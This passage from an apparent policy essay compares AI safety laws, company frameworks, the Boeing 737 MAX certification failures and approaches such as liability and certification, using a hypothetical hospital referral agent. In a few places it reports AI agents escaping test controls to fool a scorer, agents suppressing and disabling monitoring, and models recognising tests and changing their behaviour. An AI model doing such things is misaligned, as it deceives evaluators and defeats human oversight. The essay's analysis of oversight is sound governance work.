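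The field is small, and many of the people who know how to examine these systems learned to do so at a developer. A strict rule barring them for four years could leave an evaluator with nobody who understands the systems. American heart specialists use a milder rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with a relevant financial tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. METR could have done something similar by letting the person in job talks analyse data but not decide the conclusions.

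Protecting trade secrets can also weaken evaluators' independence. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators were discussing a rule to bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks to a rival less likely, but if it applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer for access. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators are useful partly because they can spread their research across several developers, which works only if such access becomes normal practice.

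As a paying customer, the hospital could choose and pay the evaluator itself and make the software firm's cooperation a condition of the contract, which the public cannot do. The evaluator would then have less reason to please the firm, but it might have some reason to please the hospital, which would find bad news very inconvenient if it had already dismissed most of its clerks.

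## What laws and company commitments require

The public has no contract like the hospital's, so it depends on laws and on what developers have promised. The main laws on the most capable models are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The United States has no federal law of this kind. A White House accord, agreements that let government institutes test models, and the companies' own safety policies are all voluntary.

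A developer that only has to publish a plan and follow it can comply fully with a weak plan. A developer that has to produce evidence about how its systems behave may find that the evidence is bad. Most of the American rules concern the plan. This is how the rules stood in early December 2026:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Before release | After release | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Date of effect |
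| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the largest models | Evaluation, including deliberate attacks | Serious-incident reports, continued risk assessment | The Commission; external evaluators under the Code of Practice | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Testing, technical documents, conformity assessment | Monitoring in use, serious-incident reports | Market authorities; outside certification for some systems | As above | December 2027 or August 2028 |
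| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Own framework, report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
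| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Outside verifiers and auditors | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | State standards for the checkers | None for developers who stay out | January 2027 for SB 813 |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls during training | Internal controls in use | Auditor or evaluator the company works with | None | Signed September 2026 |
| UK and US testing agreements | Developers that agree | Government tests of models they provide | Further tests | The institutes themselves | None | Latest US agreements May 2026 |
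| Company frameworks | The company that wrote them | Its own tests and thresholds | Its own monitoring | Usually at its discretion | None, unless a law makes them binding | Until the company revises them |

### Plans that developers write for themselves

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of models. The developer chooses the tests and thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework.

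The effect of SB 53 on outside testing depends on how a developer words its framework. Charnock and colleagues quote existing policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". If a framework under SB 53 used those words, a developer could skip outside testing without clearly breaking it. The law therefore gives cautious companies a reason to keep promises vague, because a developer that promised ten weeks of outside testing and allowed nine would be in breach.

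Before releasing a new model, a large developer also has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. These summaries contain some evidence about the model, but the developer decides what to measure and can redact trade secrets. For a model used only inside the company, the developer doesn't have to publish these summaries. Instead, it sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was reported at all, it would have been in one of these confidential summaries.

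Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found the agents' message board would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

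New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, except for Illinois' audits.

The maximum fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large.

### What counts as an incident

The state could learn about outcomes from incident reports, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if somebody is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring is covered only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it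 and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach would qualify only if it counted as deception. The agents did get round OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit break-ins, not deception of OpenAI. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A more recent discovery fits the definition better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the attorney general as saying that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Somebody would still have to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

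If the referral agent overlooked an urgency mark and left 3,500 patients in the wrong queue, the failure would not qualify, even if 60 of them came to serious harm. The number would be high enough, but the law counts only harm that a model causes by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing cyberattacks or acts resembling serious crimes without meaningful supervision, or by escaping control.

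Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July and announced it the next day. The deadline would have been 4 August under California's 15-day limit and 23 July under Illinois' 72-hour limit. Both limits run from when the developer learns of the incident. Even if Anthropic's three breaches had been reportable, Anthropic would therefore not have reported them late, although the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

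The reports are exempt from public-records requests. California must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2029. These summaries will give the number of reported incidents, but the laws don't require them to include how many runs or hours of use the incidents came from.

### Illinois audits developers, California approves auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can forbid notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

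Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is accurate, but the auditor mainly verifies compliance with the section of the Act that requires frameworks, reports and truthful statements. If a developer's framework doesn't mention agents that communicate with one another, an auditor could find full compliance while hundreds of agents were using an unsanctioned message board.

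The audit goes further in that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. A good assessment could expose a breakdown in communication like the one at OpenAI.

The Act has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than most voluntary reviews do. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor, though OpenAI could. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different one the following year, as the factories in Gujarat could.

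California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations and sets requirements for their expertise and methods, according to the office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. California will not require developers to hire an auditor, whereas Illinois will require audits but will not approve the auditors in advance.

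### Two sets of duties in the EU

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from systems built with it. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model, whatever its own policy says, must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act requires this evidence about the model but doesn't set a pass mark.

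These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, ask for access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, hundreds of times the Californian limit for a single violation.

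Developers can use the Commission's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. Charnock and colleagues quote its rule that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The rule has exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, and for a developer that looked for a qualified evaluator early enough but failed to find one. With so few qualified organisations, the second exception could matter a great deal.

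The Code also has a more useful definition of an incident. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if no one has been injured. The Hugging Face breach would fit this definition more easily than it fits SB 53, but part of the incident may fall outside the Act because the research model had never been on the EU market.

The duties on high-risk systems deal most directly with what happens after release. High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or emergency triage, and AI in some products that already need safety approval. The provider has to test the system before sale and then collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The deployer has to monitor it, tell the provider about risks and keep its logs for at least six months.

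If the referral agent counted as high-risk, the software firm would have to find out from hospitals how the agent's referrals turned out, rather than rely indefinitely on 3,000 test letters. Six months of logs would also let the hospital trace an error it discovered after 60 days.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products, which may include the referral agent. Until then, the AI Act does not require monitoring of these systems, though other laws, such as those on medical devices, may require it for some of them.

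### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office cited public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and security.

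The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations. According to the article, the complaint also claims that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. It says it has published technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

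Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would come to $200,000, but counting a million misled customers separately would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

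The suit would hold OpenAI to a stricter standard than SB 53's framework rules do, because OpenAI could have followed its own plan exactly and still have created a public nuisance. The suit could also make it riskier for developers to break voluntary promises, because if a court finds that a company's safety assurances misled the public, other developers' assurances may become enforceable in the same way.

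### The Accord and the testing agreements

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to put controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

The outside assessment is meant to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended" (the Accord, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is a better question than whether the company followed its paperwork, because an evaluator could answer it by attacking the controls. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The evaluators report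 to the board committee, and the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish their findings and sets no penalty for a company that ignores them.

The testing agreements with AISI and CAISSI can produce the most direct evidence, because government staff run the tests. But neither institute can require access to a model or stop a release. In June Trump also ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August that was supposed to end the companies' confusion about the rules. Nobody has published those rules, so outsiders can't check whether a company has followed them.

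Congress may replace some state AI requirements. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to override only the weaker state laws, and that the other has not agreed. The administration has also tried to override state AI laws, but its main attempts over the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

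### A framework its author can rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, promising to pause if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for a model's capabilities. The third version, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

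Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that evaluations could not yet show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Both reasons have some force. METR later disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's mid-July models had passed an early-warning threshold, which illustrates the second. However, uncertainty about a threshold could equally justify stopping sooner. Under the new policy, Anthropic itself also judges whether its lead is large enough for a pause.

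OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing the requirements.

SB 53 limits such revisions only slightly. If a large developer made the same change to the framework it publishes under the law, it would have to post the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general could fine it for breaking the old promise while that promise still applied, or for misleading the public about the change. The developer would not have to show that the new framework was as safe as the old one.

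## How responsibility should be divided

Suppose the developer updates the model underneath the referral agent. The new version scores higher on medical questions, but it misreads an abbreviation that some doctors use for suspected cancer, and the agent's serious errors rise from one a day to 20. Nobody notices for 30 days, and in that time the agent misdirects about 570 more patients than it would have with the old model. The developer tested its model, the software firm tested its agent before the sale, and the hospital bought a product that had passed, so each can point to somebody else's check.

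### Five grounds for a duty

Five common grounds for deciding who should be responsible are who knows about the danger, who controls the system, who profits from it, who can compel others to act, and who bears the harm. The first three all point to the baker when a baker sells bad bread, but they point to several parties in the case of the referral agent.

The developer knows what it changed in the model, the software firm has the 3,000 marked letters, and the hospital finds out what happened to the patients. The developer can restore the old version, the firm can switch to another model, and the hospital can send letters back to its clerks. The developer and the firm earn fees, while the hospital saves on wages. Only a court or a regulator can compel a company that refuses to act, though a good contract gives the hospital some of that power. The patients, who bear most of the harm, have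 almost no knowledge of the system or control over it.

Different grounds for responsibility support different duties. Knowing about a problem is the best reason to make someone report it, having control is the best reason to make them stop it, and making a profit is a good reason to make them pay for it. Being harmed is a reason to give someone rights, such as a right to compensation, but hardly a reason to give them duties.

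The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In this case, that seems to be the software firm. If it had tested the updated agent on its 3,000 marked letters, the agent would have had a more than 99% chance of making at least one serious error, assuming an error rate of one in 500. But the firm would have had to know about the update, so this check depended on the developer telling it.

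### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

Aviation has long dealt with the split in knowledge between regulator and manufacturer by letting the manufacturer's own engineers do some of the regulator's checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to approve Boeing's designs on its behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification of the 737 MAX. The delegated work included the plans covering MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command.

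Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, false readings from one sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a test result that the FAA did not learn about. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required Boeing to report it.

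In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the plan. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

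According to AIN (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing submitted its formal risk assessments of MCAS more than four years into the five-year certification process, which FAA managers said was not unusual. As at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, information the organisation had did not reach the people who needed it.

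The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both had followed the established certification process. Following the process therefore didn't ensure that the regulator understood a system critical to the aircraft's safety.

The FAA delegated the checks to people who understood the aircraft but depended on Boeing for their careers. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Some still raised the right concerns inside the company. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that such warnings neither changed the design enough nor reached the FAA.

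There are also arguments for delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges significant advances in aviation safety over the previous two decades, when the FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers. Those advances may have had other causes, but they count against the view that delegation is bound to fail. The public also couldn't always rely on the FAA's own judgement. On another Boeing aircraft, the 787, FAA managers overruled their technical experts about a lightning protection feature.

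### The reforms, and a test of a delegate

In 2020 Congress made it illegal to put undue pressure on the employees who represent the FAA. The same law repealed two 2018 provisions that had told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, FAA staff now review each new representative at the main aircraft manufacturers, and the representatives can speak freely to FAA officials at any time. The agency also drafted rules on what safety-critical information a manufacturer must disclose, including later changes to that information. These disclosure rules address the failure over MCAS more directly than extra inspectors would.

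The results took longer to appear. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes ineffective. In August 2026, the FAA approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, after almost a decade of review. This time, the FAA (2026) says, its own staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

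The FAA also found a good way to test whether it could delegate a task. From September 2025, it and Boeing alternated weeks issuing the final certificates for some individual aircraft. The FAA (2026) reports that the production quality findings were comparable over eight months, so in July 2026 it gave the task back to Boeing. The comparison is limited because Boeing presumably knew about it, and because it concerned whether Boeing built each aircraft correctly, whereas the fault in MCAS was in the design.

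### Should developers have to prove safety first?

Some proposals put the burden of proof on the developer. Feakins and colleagues want it to build a safety case from the start of development, and OpenAI's chief executive and president want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new level of capability. The argument is that this gives developers a reason to look for problems, because every question they haven't investigated counts against release. If a regulator has to prove that a system is dangerous, developers gain by not looking.

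*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), published by the research group AI Impacts, criticises proposals that have a developer build a system, test it and then release it or send it back for more work. One of Korzekwa's two reasons why this fails for advanced AI is that nobody can yet reliably judge a finished system's safety from its behaviour in tests. He cites an experiment on simulated evolution in which a researcher paused after each mutation, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it.

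His other reason is that an advanced system can do serious harm while still in development. This was mostly a forecast when he wrote it in 2023, but the Hugging Face breach is now a clear example.

A supporter of the burden of proof can answer the point about timing by moving the deadline to before training, as OpenAI's September guidelines do for some training runs. An earlier deadline doesn't improve the evidence, though, so it doesn't answer the point about tests. Korzekwa accepts that product-safety rules may be useful in combination with others, and he offers no alternative because he isn't sure which approaches would work.

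His objections are much weaker against products like the referral agent. The agent can't misdirect anyone until the firm connects it to a live booking system, and doctors can recognise most of its mistakes. The firm could reasonably be required to show that each new version works before patients depend on it. The developer of the most capable models might be unable to meet the same requirement.

### Certification by independent bodies

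In certification, an organisation that neither builds nor buys the system checks it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that customers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, a problem economists call a market for lemons. Suppose half the referral agents on sale come from careful developers and are worth $100,000 each to a hospital, while the other half come from careless developers and are worth $40,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most $70,000, the average value. If it costs careful developers $80,000 to supply an agent, they lose money on every sale and leave the market.

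Publishing more information doesn't solve this on its own. A firm that documents its product's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and to lawyers suing it, which it could avoid by staying quiet. A certificate could let a careful firm prove its quality with less risk.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine systems in use, including the staff and procedures around them. The lowest tier would rely mostly on evidence that responsible companies already produce, and higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people. Certification would be voluntary, but customers could make it hard to avoid, as large companies did with SOC 2, a standard for auditing data security, when they began to require it from suppliers. Some states also give certifiers official standing, and in June Connecticut approved a pilot programme for independent verification organisations.

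The proposal relies partly on test results, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves give reason to doubt. They warn that capable systems increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. But when they consider whether certification is feasible, they answer that developers already have plenty of evidence, including test results, which certifiers need only standardise and verify. Putting test results in a standard format wouldn't make them less misleading if the system had changed its behaviour for the test.

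Their best reply is that the higher tiers would depend on real outcomes. This works for the referral agent, because someone eventually notices when patients have gone to the wrong clinic, but not for a disaster that must not happen even once. Certifiers would also need income that didn't depend on pleasing the companies they certify, or they could end up like the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

### Government inspectors with the power to refuse

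The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded in 2024 that evaluations alone can't establish whether products built on large AI models are safe. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute wants regulators to have the power to scrutinise models and their applications, and possibly to block releases that appear unsafe. A developer that disagrees with a warning published by embedded evaluators can carry on, but a regulator with the power to block releases could stop it.

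The government might know too little to use the power well. The FAA has about 7,400 people working on aviation safety, and it still failed to understand MCAS in time. The American institute that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, enough to pay about 50 people $200,000 each. Penalties can also be too small to matter. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay an initial $12 million to settle 13 FAA investigations. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion.

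Inspectors don't have to check everything, however. They can do the most safety-critical work themselves, as the FAA did with the MAX-7, and require companies to disclose the rest. But this would delay releases, and if a regulator took even a year to approve each model, developers would have replaced many of them before it finished. A power to block releases also wouldn't affect models that a developer uses only internally, unless it covered those too.

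### Making somebody pay

Unlike a regulator, a court doesn't have to foresee what might go wrong, because it can rule after the harm has happened. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to use everything it knew to prevent that harm.

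Liability's effect on testing depends on whether injured people can win their cases. Suppose repeating its tests after every update would cost the software firm $200,000 a year and prevent $1 million of harm to patients. If the firm had to pay for all that harm, it would test. But if only one patient in ten could prove that the agent caused a delay in treatment, the firm would expect to pay $100,000, and skipping the tests would be cheaper. Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages by ten, though they would need to know how many injured patients never sued.

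The problem is worse for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims. Weil proposes awarding extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct risked a disaster too large to insure. This would give developers a reason to take near misses seriously. But a judge would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, probably from expert evidence as disputed as the evidence about safety. Liability therefore seems better suited to frequent, traceable injuries than to rare and enormous ones.

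### Leaving it to the companies

Marc Andreessen, an investor in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that developers should be free to build AI as fast as they can. He thinks existing laws cover most of the ways people might misuse it. On this view, companies understand their own systems best and can respond within hours, while rules written today would be out of date next year. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra although no regulator had told it to.

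A company can reverse such decisions as freely as it makes them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call internal governance necessary but fragile, and point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. At Boeing, the people who knew about the danger of the MAX worked for managers who kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

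Companies have a strong incentive to make their products safe when customers can see faults quickly, because an unsafe product damages a company's reputation and eventually its profits. The incentive is weak when the harm appears late or falls on people who aren't customers, which are also the cases where outsiders most want protection.

### When the evidence cannot support the claim

In their paper on evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations shouldn't be the main way of ensuring that AI systems are safe, because they can't establish an upper limit on what a system can do. The paper recommends gradual improvements. Two of their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and call for an international halt to developing more capable AI. They think that if a mistake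 could kill everyone and no available test could rule that mistake out, the only safe course is not to build the system.

If one careful company paused development, it might only let a less careful one take the lead, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. Supporters of a pause therefore want governments to agree on one. That agreement would need inspectors too, and they might miss secret training. Still, large data centres use so much electricity and so many specialised chips that they should be easier to find than a hidden intention inside a model.

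A narrower rule would stop only the activities for which a developer lacks the necessary evidence. OpenAI did something like this in September, when it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Under such a rule, a hospital could keep using an agent built on an existing model, because that use depends on a modest claim that doctors can check. The hard part would be deciding who judges whether the evidence is good enough, since a developer that loses money every day of the halt is poorly placed to do so.

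### Deployers and publishers of open weights

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a convincing email might be marketing or fraud. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, which puts more of the responsibility on the people who use it. In the hospital, only the staff know whether clerks still check the agent's choices or whether a closed clinic has reopened.

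But a deployer often sees too little of a model's output to discover a fault in it. A clinic that handles 50 letters a day would see one serious error every ten days at the agent's new rate, and might take months to recognise a pattern. If 1,000 such clinics used the same model, there would be 100 errors a day, and a developer that received their reports could notice the pattern almost at once. So it makes sense to require deployers to report errors and developers to collect the reports, and to hold deployers responsible mainly for their own staff and for uses the seller had warned against.

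When a model's weights are open, whoever runs it controls updates and repairs, and the publisher might earn nothing from that use. This is a good reason to make whoever deploys the system responsible for monitoring and repairing it. Similarly, when free software is supplied outside any business, the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes the company that builds it into a product liable for defects.

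Moving duties to the deployer works only if the deployer wants to prevent harm. When somebody downloads a model to attack a hospital, the deployer is the attacker. A publisher therefore can't pass on the duty to find out, before release, what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, because it is the last party that can prevent the model from spreading. Andreessen, by contrast, wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

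### The hospital after the update

Each approach gives a different answer about the 30 days in which the agent misdirected 570 extra patients:

| Approach | Who should have noticed | Who could have stopped it | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer proves safety | The software firm, whose proof covered only the old model | The firm, by refusing to run the new model without new proof | The firm for the tests; patients for the harm, unless another law compensates them |
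| Certification | The certifier, if updates require a new check | The certifier, by suspending the certificate, if the hospital acts on it | The firm for the certificate; patients for the harm, as above |
| Government inspection | The regulator, if the developer or firm has to report updates | The regulator, by ordering the firm to withdraw the agent | Taxpayers or the industry for inspections; the firm for any fine |
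| Liability | Whichever company expects a court to blame it | The developer, the firm or the hospital | The company that loses in court, or its insurer; patients who can't prove their case |
| Self-policing | The developer and the firm, under their own policies | The same companies, or the hospital | Mostly the patients and the hospital, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Halt to development | The body that enforces the halt, if the update is a more capable model | That body, before the developer trains the model | Everyone who goes without better models |

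A halt would have prevented the harm only if the update was a new and more capable model, because it probably would not have applied to an adjustment of an existing one. Liability does the most to get the patients compensated, but it might not have shortened the 30 days by much unless the companies had expected to be held liable. Proof, certification and inspection could each have prevented nearly all the harm, as long as someone had to report the update and someone else had to act on the report.

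A sensible combination of these approaches for the referral agent would require the developer to announce every update, the firm to repeat its tests before using the update, and the hospital to keep checking a sample of referrals. The firm would be liable to patients and could recover the money from the developer if the developer had failed to announce the update. A patient would then need to sue only one company, without first working out which part of the system had failed. A government inspector would add little to this routine work and would do more good examining the most capable models, which could cause more harm than any company could pay for.

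### Duties that cannot be handed on

An organisation can pay somebody else to do a check, but it can't hand on some duties. Only the developer can reliably know when it has changed its model, so testing by others can't replace its duty to tell them. The hospital can let the firm run the agent, but the hospital has to keep the ability to stop using it, because the firm loses money when the agent stops. A regulator can let a company's engineers take measurements, but it still has to decide how much risk the public should accept, and it has to understand the parts whose failure would kill people. The FAA's mistake with MCAS was to hand over so much of the work that it no longer understood what it was approving.

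Parties that rely on one another's checks can also have fewer checks than they think. Suppose the firm, a certifier and the hospital each have a 90% chance of catching a fault. If they look independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if the certifier only reads the firm's test results and the hospital only reads the certificate, there is only one check, and it misses the fault one time in ten. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem when a misunderstanding between them left test models connected to the internet.

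The contract can close part of this gap by stating who has to look at the evidence for each check first-hand, and what happens if nobody does. The booking system could compare the model's version number with that of the last version the firm had tested and the hospital had approved, and send every letter to the clerks if the two didn't match. On that Monday, the clerks would have had to handle all the letters themselves, and somebody would have called the firm to ask why.
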